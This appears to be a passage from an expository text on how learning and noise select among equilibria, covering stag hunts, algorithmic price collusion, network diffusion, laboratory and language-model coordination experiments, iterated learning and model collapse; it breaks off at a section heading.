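1. **Play.** Each player has a belief about how the others behave and keeps to one policy for a long stretch of play.
2. **Test.** Some players, chosen at random, check whether what they observed fits their belief within a set tolerance.
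3. **Resample.** Players whose belief fails the test draw a new one at random. Players whose belief passes usually keep it, but replace it anyway with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is what they expect to earn over time and f is an increasing function.
4. **Respond.** Each player adopts a policy that is nearly the best response to their belief, with a little randomness.

Without exploration or testing errors, play stops changing once every player's belief passes its test. If the tolerance and the added randomness are small enough, these resting states are close to Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

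The player who expects the least is the most likely to disturb a resting state. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag, and one of them draws the belief that the other will hunt hare. That hunter switches to hare, which makes both beliefs wrong. Both beliefs fail their next test, both hunters draw new ones, and the pair can reach any equilibrium without further exploration. Wang and Wu assume that, for any player, some change of belief can always make everyone else's beliefs wrong in this way.

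The resistance to leaving an equilibrium is the lowest f(V) among its players, wherever they go next. In Young's tree method, the total for each equilibrium is the sum of all the exit resistances minus its own. The equilibrium with the highest exit resistance therefore has the lowest total, and this is the equilibrium where the worst-off player expects the most.

For the hunters, this reverses the usual result. If f is the average daily payoff and ξ = 0.01, a hunter explores with probability 10⁻⁸ at all-stag and 10⁻⁶ at all-hare, so the pair spends roughly 100 times as long at all-stag. In the original model with ten hunters, making satisfied hunters err less often would not have been enough to select stag. If each hunter erred with probability ε raised to the power of their payoff, leaving all-stag would take three mistakes, with a joint probability of order ε¹² (3 × 4 = 12), and leaving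 all-hare would take eight, with a joint probability of order ε²⁴ (8 × 3 = 24), so hare would still be selected. Wang and Wu's rule selects stag because a single exploring player is enough to end either equilibrium, so the sizes of the basins no longer matter.

This requires tests so reliable that an error is less likely than every player exploring at once. For the two hunters, the probability of an error must be at most about 10⁻¹⁸. Players must therefore collect a lot of data before each decision.

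The rule favours the worst-off player, even when this lowers the total payoff. In the game with conventions A and B, it selects B, where both groups get 2, over A, where they get 5 and 1. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, proved an earlier version of the theorem for one-shot games and showed that players can shift the outcome in their favour by exploring more. If the first group counted its payoffs at a tenth of their value when deciding whether to explore, its transformed payoff would be 0.5 at A and 0.2 at B. Both are lower than the second group's payoffs, so the rule would select A, where the first group actually gets 5 instead of 2.

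### Why the same rule favours cartels

Wang and Wu apply their rule to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms produce whole units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they meet only once, the competitive equilibrium is for each to produce 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. If each produced 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18, but either firm could then earn 20 by raising its own output to 4.

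Firms that meet every day and remember recent output can sustain the higher price by each producing 3. If either deviates, both produce 4 for the next two days. A cheating firm gains 2 once and loses 2 on each of those two days, so a patient firm doesn't cheat. Competing every day is also an equilibrium, but the learning rule selects collusion because the worse-off firm earns 18 under collusion and 16 under competition.

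The same rule that moved the hunters out of a bad equilibrium leads here to collusion, which is bad for the buyers. The buyers are not players, so their losses don't affect how long an equilibrium lasts. Collusion cuts their purchases from 8 units to 6. Their surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls by 14, from 32 to 18, while the firms together gain 4.

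Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe output accurately enough, some settings of the learning rule make every stochastically stable state collusive. In a collusive state, even the worst-off firm earns more than the competitive benchmark. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. A longer memory never reduces the worst-off firm's expected payoff at the selected equilibrium, because a firm that remembers ten days can still use any strategy that needs only five.

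Real pricing software may work very differently from this rule, which requires players to know the structure of the game, coordinate their stretches of play, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the length of memory. Two firms with seven output levels each can produce 49 different daily outcomes, so a five-day memory has about 280 million possible histories.

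Imitation would have the opposite effect in this market. As long as the price is above zero, the firm that produces more earns more, so its rival copies it. Output then tends to rise until no profit is left, which benefits buyers.

### Does algorithmic collusion last?

Most research on collusion between algorithms concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of what each action will earn. Under ε-greedy exploration, the algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. In simulations, such algorithms often end up charging high prices.

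Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, conclude that collusive prices would not last if exploration continued. They study algorithms that don't remember past prices, in a class of games that includes price competition, some auctions and the prisoner's dilemma. Any common price can persist without exploration, but only the competitive equilibrium is stochastically stable when exploration is rare and never stops.

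For example, suppose two shops each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each shop estimates what it will earn from each price, and after each day it moves its estimate for the price it charged halfway towards what it earned that day. Both start with estimates of 3 for the high price and 1 for the low price, so both charge the high price.

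One day, a shop tries the low price and earns 4. Its estimate for that price rises to 2.5, which isn't enough to change its behaviour, but the estimate stays there until the shop next charges the low price. When either shop experiments again, perhaps months later, it starts a price war that ends with both shops charging the low price and valuing the high one at 0.75. To return to the high price, both would have to try it on the same day, because a shop that tries it alone earns nothing.

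If each shop experiments on 1% of days, collusion lasts about 100 days on average and competition about 10,000. Xu and Zhao's proof uses the same asymmetry. A series of single experiments can move the shops from any collusive resting state to the competitive one, but no single experiment can move them back.

Xu and Zhao attribute the high prices in simulations to too little learning. Algorithms that value future profits add their best estimate of those profits to every Q-value, and heavy exploration early on inflates the estimates. The returns from undercutting then fall short of these estimates, both firms go back to higher prices, and the cycle repeats. If the firms happen to reach the same high price as exploration ends, they get stuck there. In simulations with a small constant rate of exploration, prices became competitive when the discount factor, the weight on future profits, was below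 0.75. Xu and Zhao suggest that a price floor, though it allows a little collusion, could prevent much more, because winning at the minimum price would still be profitable enough to keep firms competing.

The form of exploration also matters for algorithms. Xu and Zhao cite work by Arthur Dolgopolov showing that ε-greedy Q-learning leads to competition in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Boltzmann exploration, which uses the logit formula, may lead to collusion. One reason may be that under Boltzmann exploration, algorithms experiment less when their estimates are further apart. In the example of the two shops, the estimates for the two prices initially differ by 2 while the shops collude, but the difference settles at 1 or less once they compete, so the shops would experiment less while colluding.

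Researchers disagree about what happens without these persistent experiments. According to Xu and Zhao, John Asker and colleagues showed that any price can last once exploration vanishes, but they assumed unreasonably low starting estimates. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza approximated Q-learning with a noiseless equation and found that cooperation can be stable. Xu and Zhao object that this result depends on symmetry, since both algorithms must return to cooperation together. The shops in the price war above never return to the high price on the same day, whereas two perfectly synchronised algorithms would.

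Wang and Wu's opposite conclusion is consistent with Xu and Zhao's theorem because the two results make different assumptions about memory. Firms without memory can't punish undercutting, so collusion isn't an equilibrium and continued exploration destroys it. Collusion can be an equilibrium when firms have memory, and exploration that depends on satisfaction then selects it. Neither result covers Q-learning that remembers past prices, although in simulations such algorithms seem to learn to punish undercutting. It is unclear whether collusion among them would survive endless ε-greedy exploration.

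### Choosing noise that selects a good equilibrium

Bergin and Lipman's theorem implies that a designer who can control the noise can, in principle, select any equilibrium by choosing the right pattern of noise. The obvious way is to add noise at the bad equilibrium, but the learner then needs a signal that distinguishes the bad equilibrium from the good one. The lender's forecasting error can't be that signal, because its expected squared error is 0.09 at both equilibria. A lender that explored more when its forecasts were poor would therefore explore equally at both. Its exploration would have to depend on the default rate or its profits instead.

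Even a high default rate may not show that exploration is worthwhile. Some borrowers might default 90% of the time at any interest rate. Extra noise would then make the lender's forecasts worse without leading to a better equilibrium. To distinguish these borrowers from those who default because their interest rate is high, the lender has to know how borrowers would respond to a lower rate.

Engineers have designed exploration rules for systems such as wireless networks, where each device knows only its own payoff. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) builds on a rule in which contented agents rarely experiment and discontented ones keep trying new actions until they accept one, which is more likely when the resulting payoff is high. If the game has any equilibria in fixed actions, the agents spend nearly all their time in the long run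 at those with the highest total payoff.

Taupin and colleagues add that an agent should stop experimenting once it gets the highest possible payoff, so the designer must know what that payoff is. The agents must also be able to affect one another. Otherwise, an agent could settle on an action that is best for itself but harms the others, and nothing they did would give it a reason to switch. If payoffs are noisy, each agent has to repeat an action for many rounds and average the results, because one lucky payoff can make a poor action look good.

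An agent that judges its payoff only against its own past may fail to notice a bad equilibrium. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, studies agents that reinforce an action less when it pays below their running average. A hunter who has caught hare for years, averaging 3, would be content with 3 even though stag would pay 4. Chasparis notes that in earlier schemes of this kind, small random perturbations could rule out outcomes that were not equilibria. With these perturbations, learning in coordination games favoured the set of equilibria in fixed actions, but the analysis didn't show how often each equilibrium would occur.

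The designer also has to decide how much noise to add. The lender's bad equilibrium is about 3.5 times as hard to leave as the good one, so the noise above 0.4 must have more than 3.5 times the variance of the noise below it for learning to select the good equilibrium in the long run. Cutting the number of loans above 0.4 to a third would not be enough, but cutting it to a quarter would. To work this out in advance, the lender would need to know its response function between the two equilibria.

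## How long selection takes, in theory and in experiments

Noise that favours a good equilibrium in the long run helps people only if they reach that equilibrium soon enough. The ten hunters took 24 years on average to move from all-stag to all-hare, the equilibrium that their mistakes favoured. A hundred hunters with the same payoffs and the same 1% mistake rate would need to make at least 26 mistakes on a single day to leave all-stag. The probability of that is about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁹, so the expected wait is 8 × 10²⁵ years. All-hare is still the only stochastically stable state, but no real group would last long enough to reach it.

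The number of mistakes needed rises in proportion to the population, so the expected wait rises exponentially. Smaller steps have the same effect on a single learner, which is why the lender with a step size of 0.001 would need about 10²⁰ loans to leave even its less durable equilibrium. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, history largely determines how they play. Weidenholzer's (2010) survey, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Many people consider the layout inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently are very unlikely to displace it in any reasonable time.

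### Neighbours switch sooner than crowds

Now place the hundred hunters on a circle and let each of them meet only the two hunters next to them. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. One mistake can now start a chain. A hunter goes after hare by accident, a neighbour responds by hunting hare too, and the pair then supports itself, because each has a neighbour who hunts hare. The cluster grows at both ends. (This assumes that the hunters don't all reconsider on the same day. If they did, the hunter who made the mistake would go back to stag just as the neighbours left it.)

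At a 1% mistake rate, about one such accident happens every day, and clusters grow in several places at once. The circle switches to hare within weeks rather than 8 × 10²⁵ years. Adding hunters barely changes the switching time, because a longer circle also has more accidents.

More generally, suppose that each player on a circle has k neighbours on each side, and that the risk-dominant action is a best response once a share q of the others choose it. According to Weidenholzer, the expected wait to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium is then of order 1/εᵏ, where ε is the mistake rate, however many players there are. If all N players meet each other instead, the exponent is q(N − 1), rounded up. With 101 players and q = 2/5, reaching the equilibrium takes 40 simultaneous mistakes if all players meet each other, but only one on a circle with one neighbour on each side. The circle selects the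 risk-dominant equilibrium if N is greater than (k + 1)², which allows up to nine neighbours on each side in this example.

Local interaction also makes the form of the noise less important. Suppose that players err with probability ε at the risk-dominant equilibrium but only ε² at the better one. In the crowd of 101, leaving the better equilibrium takes 40 of the rarer mistakes, which have a joint probability of order ε⁸⁰. Leaving the risk-dominant one takes 60 ordinary mistakes, which is more likely, at order ε⁶⁰, so learning selects the better equilibrium. On the circle, a single mistake, with probability of order ε², can end the better equilibrium. Ending the risk-dominant one takes at least 50 ordinary mistakes, because any two adjacent players who still play it can spread it again. Learning therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium despite the uneven noise. Weidenholzer credits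 this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi.

Local interaction therefore brings the hunters to the bad equilibrium sooner and makes it harder to prevent by changing the noise. Letting them choose their partners can help. In several models that Weidenholzer surveys, players can move between locations, so a hare hunter's neighbours may leave instead of hunting hare themselves. Places where people hunt hare empty out, and everyone gathers where people hunt stag. But players who can't move may get stuck in the worse convention.

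### Networks with long-range links

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, studied how long a risk-dominant action takes to spread through different networks when players use logit choice, which makes mistakes rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff. As the noise shrinks, this time grows like exp(2βΓ), where β is larger when there is less noise and Γ depends on the network.

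If players are spread over a space of one, two or three dimensions and interact only within a fixed distance, Γ stays bounded as the population grows. In a random network where everyone has the same number of contacts, at least three, Γ grows in proportion to the population if the action's advantage is small, so the wait is exponential in the population, as it is in a crowd. Networks with both local and long-range links can behave either way. On a two-dimensional grid, for example, the threshold is where the chance of a long-range link falls as the inverse square of its length. If the chance falls more slowly, long links are common and the wait can be exponential.

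A small group can keep a new convention only if most of its members' contacts are inside the group. On a square grid, a block of 100 players has 40 links to the outside, or 0.4 per member, while a block of 10,000 has 0.04 per member. In a typical random network, the number of outside links per member stays above a fixed level for every group of up to half the population, so outsiders keep drawing members back to the old convention.

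Long-range links speed up the spread of a disease because one contact can be enough to pass on an infection. *Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* compares human experiments with a model that also has no threshold. In the model, people move gradually towards the average of their contacts, so even a small minority has some influence. In a coordination game, however, a minority has to reach a threshold first, and extra contacts can protect the old convention.

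### Larger mistakes can remove an equilibrium

When the noise is extremely small, even the first player takes a very long time to switch, so the wait can be enormous even if it doesn't grow with the population. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, instead kept the noise fixed and asked when a large population would switch quickly.

Suppose that everyone uses an old technology that pays 1 when two users meet, and that a new one pays 1 + α. Users of different technologies get nothing. If a share x of the population has switched, a player who reconsiders chooses the new technology with probability

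f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − (2 + α)x))).

This is a response function like the lender's. When β is large, it crosses the diagonal near 0, in the middle and near 1, so the population can stay with the old technology for a time that grows exponentially with its size. More noise lifts the left end of the curve. At a critical noise level, the two lower crossings meet and vanish. The average movement then carries the population towards the new technology from any starting point, and the expected wait no longer depends on the population's size.

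Solving for the point where the lower crossings meet gives the smallest advantage that a new technology needs:

| Error rate when nobody has switched | Advantage needed for a fast switch |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 610% |
| 5% | about 74% |
| 10% | about 5% |
| 12% or more | any |

At a 5% error rate, Kreindler and Young calculate waits of about 20 to 50 periods, where each player reconsiders once per period on average. The waits are this short because the old equilibrium no longer exists, so players don't have to wait for a rare combination of errors. The lender likewise removed its bad equilibrium by making 6% of its loans at the low interest rate.

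A later paper, *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Kreindler and Young, 2012), gives conditions that hold whatever the network looks like. If everyone has the same number of contacts and the error rate is at least 5%, an advantage of more than 83% guarantees a wait that doesn't grow with the population. In any network without isolated players, an advantage of at least 150% brings the average wait below 80 periods. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* extends such bounds to several competing innovations and to networks where influence runs in only one direction.

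These bounds apply even when the new convention is worse than the old one, so a good convention can also collapse quickly. In a general coordination game, α measures how much more a player loses by a mistake at the new convention than at the old one. A hunter loses 3 by a mistake at all-hare and 1 at all-stag, so hare's advantage α is (3 − 1)/1, or 200%. If hunters who start at all-stag err at least 5% of the time, most of them will be hunting hare within 80 periods on average, regardless of the network or the number of hunters.

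Reaching an equilibrium quickly matters less if the population soon leaves it. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, therefore require that a large population both reach a set of states quickly and be very unlikely to leave it within any fixed time. In one of their examples, players on a circle respond to their two neighbours and two people chosen at random, and the risk-dominant action is the best response when at least two of these four use it. Without mistakes, isolated clusters of players who use this action tend to shrink and disappear. With an error rate above 6.5%, the population quickly reaches a state where nearly everyone uses it. At 7%, their theorem guarantees that at least 89.5% of players do.

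### Sliding to the lowest effort

Laboratory groups often settle on a convention within a few rounds, much faster than rare mistakes could select one. The best-known example comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In every round, each member of a group chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

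Any common effort is an equilibrium. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. The experiment had seven groups of 14 to 16 people, who saw only their group's lowest effort after each round. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. When fixed pairs played the same game, 12 of 14 reached an effort of 7.

Group size matters because raising your effort by one pays only if everyone else's effort is at least as high. The increase costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if they all reach that level, so the chance that they do must exceed one half. If each of the others reaches it with probability 95%, independently, that chance is 95% in a pair but only 49% in a group of 15. A large group can therefore abandon high effort even though almost everyone intends to keep it up.

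Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argued that the patterns closely matched predictions based on John Maynard Smith's idea of evolutionary stability. A behaviour is stable in this sense if a few individuals who behave differently cannot do better than the rest. If everyone chooses 7 and one person drops to 6, that person earns $1.20 and the others earn $1.10. Everyone earns less than before, but the person who dropped to 6 loses the least. Players who copied the highest earner would therefore move towards lower effort, although imitation helped the hunters in the earlier stag hunt.

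The groups began with widely differing choices, and the lowest of 15 choices is usually well below the average. Players who adjusted towards it lowered the next minimum, so the slide doesn't show that noise would have selected low effort from every starting point. Crawford (1995) later developed a model, in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, to explain why groups reached different equilibria depending on the payoff rule and the number of players. In the model, differences between players' beliefs drive the early movement and fade as the players gain experience. The group then gets locked into an equilibrium, much like a learner with shrinking steps. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on the early disagreement as well as on the game, so ten rounds of play can't show what continuing mistakes would do.

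### Stag hunts in the laboratory

In 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck tested whether stronger incentives change which equilibrium people reach. Groups of eight played a stag hunt for 75 rounds, with a random partner in each. Each group played one of three versions, in which two stag hunters always earned 45 each and a lone stag hunter earned nothing:

| Version | Hare hunter who meets a stag hunter | Two hare hunters, each | Share of stag hunters at which stag pays |
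|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentive | 35 | 40 | 80% |
| Medium incentive | 40 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak incentive | 42 | 12 | 80% |

The basins of attraction are therefore the same in all three versions. Only the payoff lost by choosing the worse action differs, and it is more than three times as large in the strong version as in the weak one. Players responded more sharply when the incentive was stronger, and their groups were more likely to end up hunting hare. This fits logit choice, since players with little at stake often keep hunting stag when hare would pay slightly more, which gives their group more chances to reach the good equilibrium. But a group that starts with fewer than 80% of its members hunting stag is already in the hare basin and can reach all-hare without any rare mistakes, so this outcome can reflect the starting point rather than long-run selection.

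Other experiments varied who played with whom. In Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), *Coordination and local interaction*, people repeatedly played a three-player game with two equilibria, one better and one safer. Fixed groups of three quickly reached the better one, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually reached the safer one, which agrees with the theory of local interaction. The same researchers later found, in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, that the number of neighbours on the circle made no long-run difference. People on a lattice were less inclined to coordinate on the better equilibrium than people on a circle with the same number of neighbours.

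Experiments have also measured mistakes. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) examined coordination on networks and found that 96% of decisions were best responses to the previous round. The other 4% were less common when they reduced the player's payoff by more, as logit choice predicts, and some people deviated more than others. Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary (2016) studied a large group whose members preferred different conventions. They found that the mistake rate depended on what the best response would earn but not on what the mistake would earn. This is closer to the idea that satisfied people experiment less.

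Both studies contradict the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely, but dropping that assumption alone wouldn't change the outcome for the ten hunters, since logit choice also selects all-hare.

A 4% mistake rate can also be used to estimate roughly how long an experiment would have to run to show long-run selection. Suppose that eight players see all the choices in their group, respond to what the other seven did in the last round, and err 4% of the time regardless of how much payoff they lose. In the stag hunts with the 80% border, two simultaneous mistakes are enough to end all-stag, which happens after 26 rounds on average. Ending all-hare requires seven simultaneous mistakes, which take nearly 800 million rounds on average. In a 75-round experiment, researchers could well see the good equilibrium collapse, but they would almost never see it recover. To estimate how much time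 a group spends at each equilibrium, they would have to see the group move back and forth many times, and few experiments last long enough for that.

### Minorities that never give in

A committed minority can overturn a convention much faster than independent mistakes can, because its members keep choosing the alternative until others join them. In 2018, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. In each round, two people earned money if they gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The confederates changed the convention when they made up at least about 25% of the group, but failed when they were a smaller share.

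A simple model shows where such a threshold can come from. Let a share c of a large population always use the new name, and let everyone else use whichever name was more common in their last m encounters. If x is the share of all choices that use the new name, the next share is

c + (1 − c) × P(more than half of m encounters use the new name).

For m = 3, the probability is 3x² − 2x³, and the equilibrium at which most people keep the old name disappears once c exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold rises to about 17% for m = 5 and 24% for m = 11. People with longer memories are harder to convert because a few unusual encounters are less likely to outnumber their other experiences.

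A large enough minority removes the old equilibrium, as the lender's low-interest loans do, so the rest of the population moves without needing chance to push it. But the model doesn't measure which name is better, and a minority could replace a good convention with a bad one in the same way. Because the two names in the experiment were equally useful, the experiment shows how a group can leave a convention but not whether groups tend to leave worse conventions for better ones.

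### Conventions among language models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game with populations of language models. In their basic setup, 24 copies of a model played in random pairs. Each copy's task was to choose the same letter as its partner, and its prompt listed only its own last few encounters and its score. The populations settled on shared letters without central instruction. The study used four models released in 2023 and 2024. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the exact letter preferences may no longer apply.

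Some letters won much more often than others, even where individual models showed no preference for them before their first encounter. In those cases the runs began alike, so the models' responses to successes and failures during the game must have favoured some letters. In urn terms, the letters had unequal basins despite equal starting shares. Testing a single model before it interacts with others could therefore miss a bias that appears only in a population.

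Committed minorities also overturned conventions among the models. The size they needed differed greatly between models and depended on which letter was already in use. Under the simple majority rule with a memory of five, the threshold would be 17% in every case, so the models were not all following that rule. As with the human groups, the letters were equally good. The runs show which convention a population reaches first and how a deliberate push can end it, but not how long each convention would last under ordinary noise.

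More capable reasoning doesn't determine which equilibrium a group reaches. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents who learn to predict one another and respond well will, under certain conditions, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game. In a repeated stag hunt, that equilibrium could be either all-stag or all-hare.

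### Investors who run on a fund

A bad equilibrium has real costs in the experiment of Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*. Fifty investors own a fund, and 30 of them decide whether to redeem their share now for 1 or to stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who redeem. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always best. Above about 0.77, staying is always best. In between, both all-stay and all-redeem are equilibria, but all-redeem is worse, because everyone would get more than 1 by staying together.

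The researchers trained 30 Q-learning algorithms in 25 separate runs of 500,000 rounds. The algorithms consistently redeemed when θ was below 0.558 and stayed when it was above. They chose the bad equilibrium in only about a fifth of the range where both equilibria exist. At the 0.558 threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if every other investor tossed a coin to decide. Anand and colleagues identify this threshold with risk dominance.

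The training schedule suggests a simple reason why the runs agree. The algorithms start by choosing entirely at random and explore less as training goes on. In the early rounds, each one learns to respond to others that are choosing at random. By the time their choices become predictable, most algorithms have already learned the same response. The agreement between runs may therefore come from these shared starting conditions, without any repeated switching between equilibria.

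The outcome changed when the researchers added a risk of default but kept the average return the same, so that investors who stayed got the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This should not matter to investors who care only about their average return. But the algorithms now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, where staying is the better choice whatever the others do. Redeeming is not an equilibrium of the game at such values, and the algorithms kept doing it because they had too little data on the payoff from staying.

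Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying is worth 1.6 on average, but each default cuts an algorithm's estimate by 10%. Five defaults in a row bring the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. At a default rate of 20%, such a streak happens about once every 3,900 rounds. The algorithm then redeems and learns nothing more about staying unless it tries staying at random. One good result would raise the estimate above 1 again, but by the end of training each algorithm makes such a try only about once every 300 rounds. Meanwhile, its redemptions lower the payoff of the investors who still stay.

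Anand and colleagues also put language-model investors, based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 from 2025, in the same game. Each decided once, with no record of earlier rounds. Default risk made almost no difference to them because they calculated expected values. But when both equilibria existed, investors given identical prompts formed different beliefs about the others, and only some redeemed. Poor arithmetic didn't cause the disagreement, since they worked out almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable. When each received a slightly noisy private signal of θ, they all reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and their choices closely followed the theoretical prediction. These results are evidence about how models reason in a single decision, but researchers would have to let them play repeatedly and respond to the results to find out which equilibrium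 they would learn.

In the Q-learning simulations, the result depends on how long the algorithms train. With default risk, the share of algorithms that redeemed was still rising at some values of θ after hundreds of thousands of rounds, and results varied widely between simulations. Anand and colleagues expect that with enough training, all-redeem would take over at every θ below 1. A researcher who stopped training earlier could find most investors staying in the fund and mistake a slow shift towards a run for a stable good equilibrium.

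## Models trained on text by and about models

The language models in the naming game influenced one another only through their prompts. If text written by one model enters the training data of the next, a habit can persist for generations because each model's output gives the next model evidence for it. Researchers who study how human languages change worked out the theory of such chains before large language models existed.

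### Chains of learners

In iterated learning, each learner forms a hypothesis from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who apply Bayes' rule and share a prior, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any examples.

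Suppose there are two languages, A and B, with different words for everything. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.8 and B a prior probability of 0.2. The learner hears one word from the previous speaker, who uses the wrong language's word 10% of the time. After hearing A's word, the learner gives A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973.

After hearing B's word, the learner still gives A a probability of 0.308. Each learner then samples a language, choosing A or B at random with these probabilities. The chance that the language changes from one learner to the next is

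- from A to B: 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.692 = 0.094
- from B to A: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

In the long run, changes in the two directions must balance, so the share of learners who speak A is 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094), or 80%, which equals the prior.

The same holds for any number of languages. If a speaker's language is drawn from the prior, the learner's updated probabilities are the chances that the speaker has each language, given the words the learner heard. A language sampled from these probabilities therefore has the same overall distribution as the speaker's, which is the prior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain reaches this distribution from any starting language, as long as the examples can eventually lead learners from any language to any other.

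Noise affects only how fast the language changes. If speakers use the wrong word 1% of the time, the chances of change fall to 0.012 and 0.048, still in a ratio of one to four. The influence of the first speaker's language now takes 11 generations to halve, up from about one. If speakers never made mistakes, the chain would keep its first language forever. Among the ten hunters, rare mistakes selected one convention almost completely because it took fewer mistakes to leave the other. Here a single error can end either language, so both are stochastically stable and the split stays at 80 to 20 however rare errors become.

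If learners instead always pick the most probable language, then with the words above, each learner adopts the language of the word they hear. Errors are equally likely in both directions, so the chain spends half its time at each language and the prior has no effect.

Suppose the two languages share half their words. A shared word gives no information, so the learner falls back on A, the favourite. With a 10% error rate on the other words, the chance of changing from B to A is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the chance of changing from A to B is 0.05. The share of learners who speak A is then 0.55/0.60, or 92%, so prior odds of 4 to 1 become 11 to 1. With a 1% error rate the share rises to 99%. Learners who sample would stay at 80% in both cases. Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same 92%, so a slight preference can have as much effect as a strong one.

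*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Michael Kalish and colleagues had chains of people learn the relation between two quantities, each from the previous person's answers. Within just four generations, the chains converged on rising straight lines, whatever relation the first person had seen.

### Chains that seem to reveal a prior

If a chain of samplers ends at the prior, an experimenter can run a chain to find out what the prior is. Zhu and Griffiths did this with language models in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). In one task, they told the model how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated ten flips, using the predicted share as the probability of heads, showed the model the result, and repeated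 the procedure. The predictions ended up close to 0% or 100%, which suggests a prior in which most coins are completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give another explanation. A model that only repeats the observed share of heads has no prior about coins, but chance still moves the record up and down until it reaches ten heads or ten tails, after which it cannot change. Because repeating the observed share leaves the expected number of heads unchanged, a chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at all heads in 30% of runs. GPT-4o mini followed this pattern closely, so its final distribution was a "false prior" that depended on the starting record.

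Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended with the same distribution from every start, as samplers should, and for the two Claude models it centred on one half. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, one of the two traps, so nearly all its chains ended in the other, all heads. Gemma 2 2B avoided predicting all heads. For these two models, a quirk that matters only at the edge of the range determined the long-run outcome. In a second task, about life expectancy, every model reached much the same distribution from every start. The models all date from 2024 and Cui and Yu used only two tasks, but the results show that one model can behave like a sampler in one task and not in another.

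### Model collapse

A model trained only on its predecessor's output can drift as the coin records do. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse", and their 2024 paper made it widely known.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out the simplest case. Their model predicts each next word with the frequency it had in the training text. Suppose that after a certain phrase, people use one word 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and that each generation trains on 100 samples from the previous one. The chance that two samples differ starts at 32% and falls by an average of 1% of its current value per generation. By a standard approximation from population genetics, one word disappears after roughly 100 generations, and the more common word is the one that remains in 80% of runs. Rare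 words disappear soonest, and a word with a 1% share has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation.

As in Pólya's urn, every set of word frequencies is a fixed point of the noiseless process. But here the steps don't shrink, so noise moves the model among these fixed points until only one word is left. The collapsed model predicts its own output perfectly, so its loss on the data it generates is zero. This equilibrium is bad if we measure how well the model matches human text, and the noise leads to it with certainty.

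The way developers generate text can make collapse much faster. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that low temperature settings, which favour likely words, remove rare outputs from the next training set. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds between two words to the power 1.25. Even without sampling error, odds of 4 to 1 become 5.7 to 1 after one generation and about 400,000 to 1 after ten.

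### How much human text is enough

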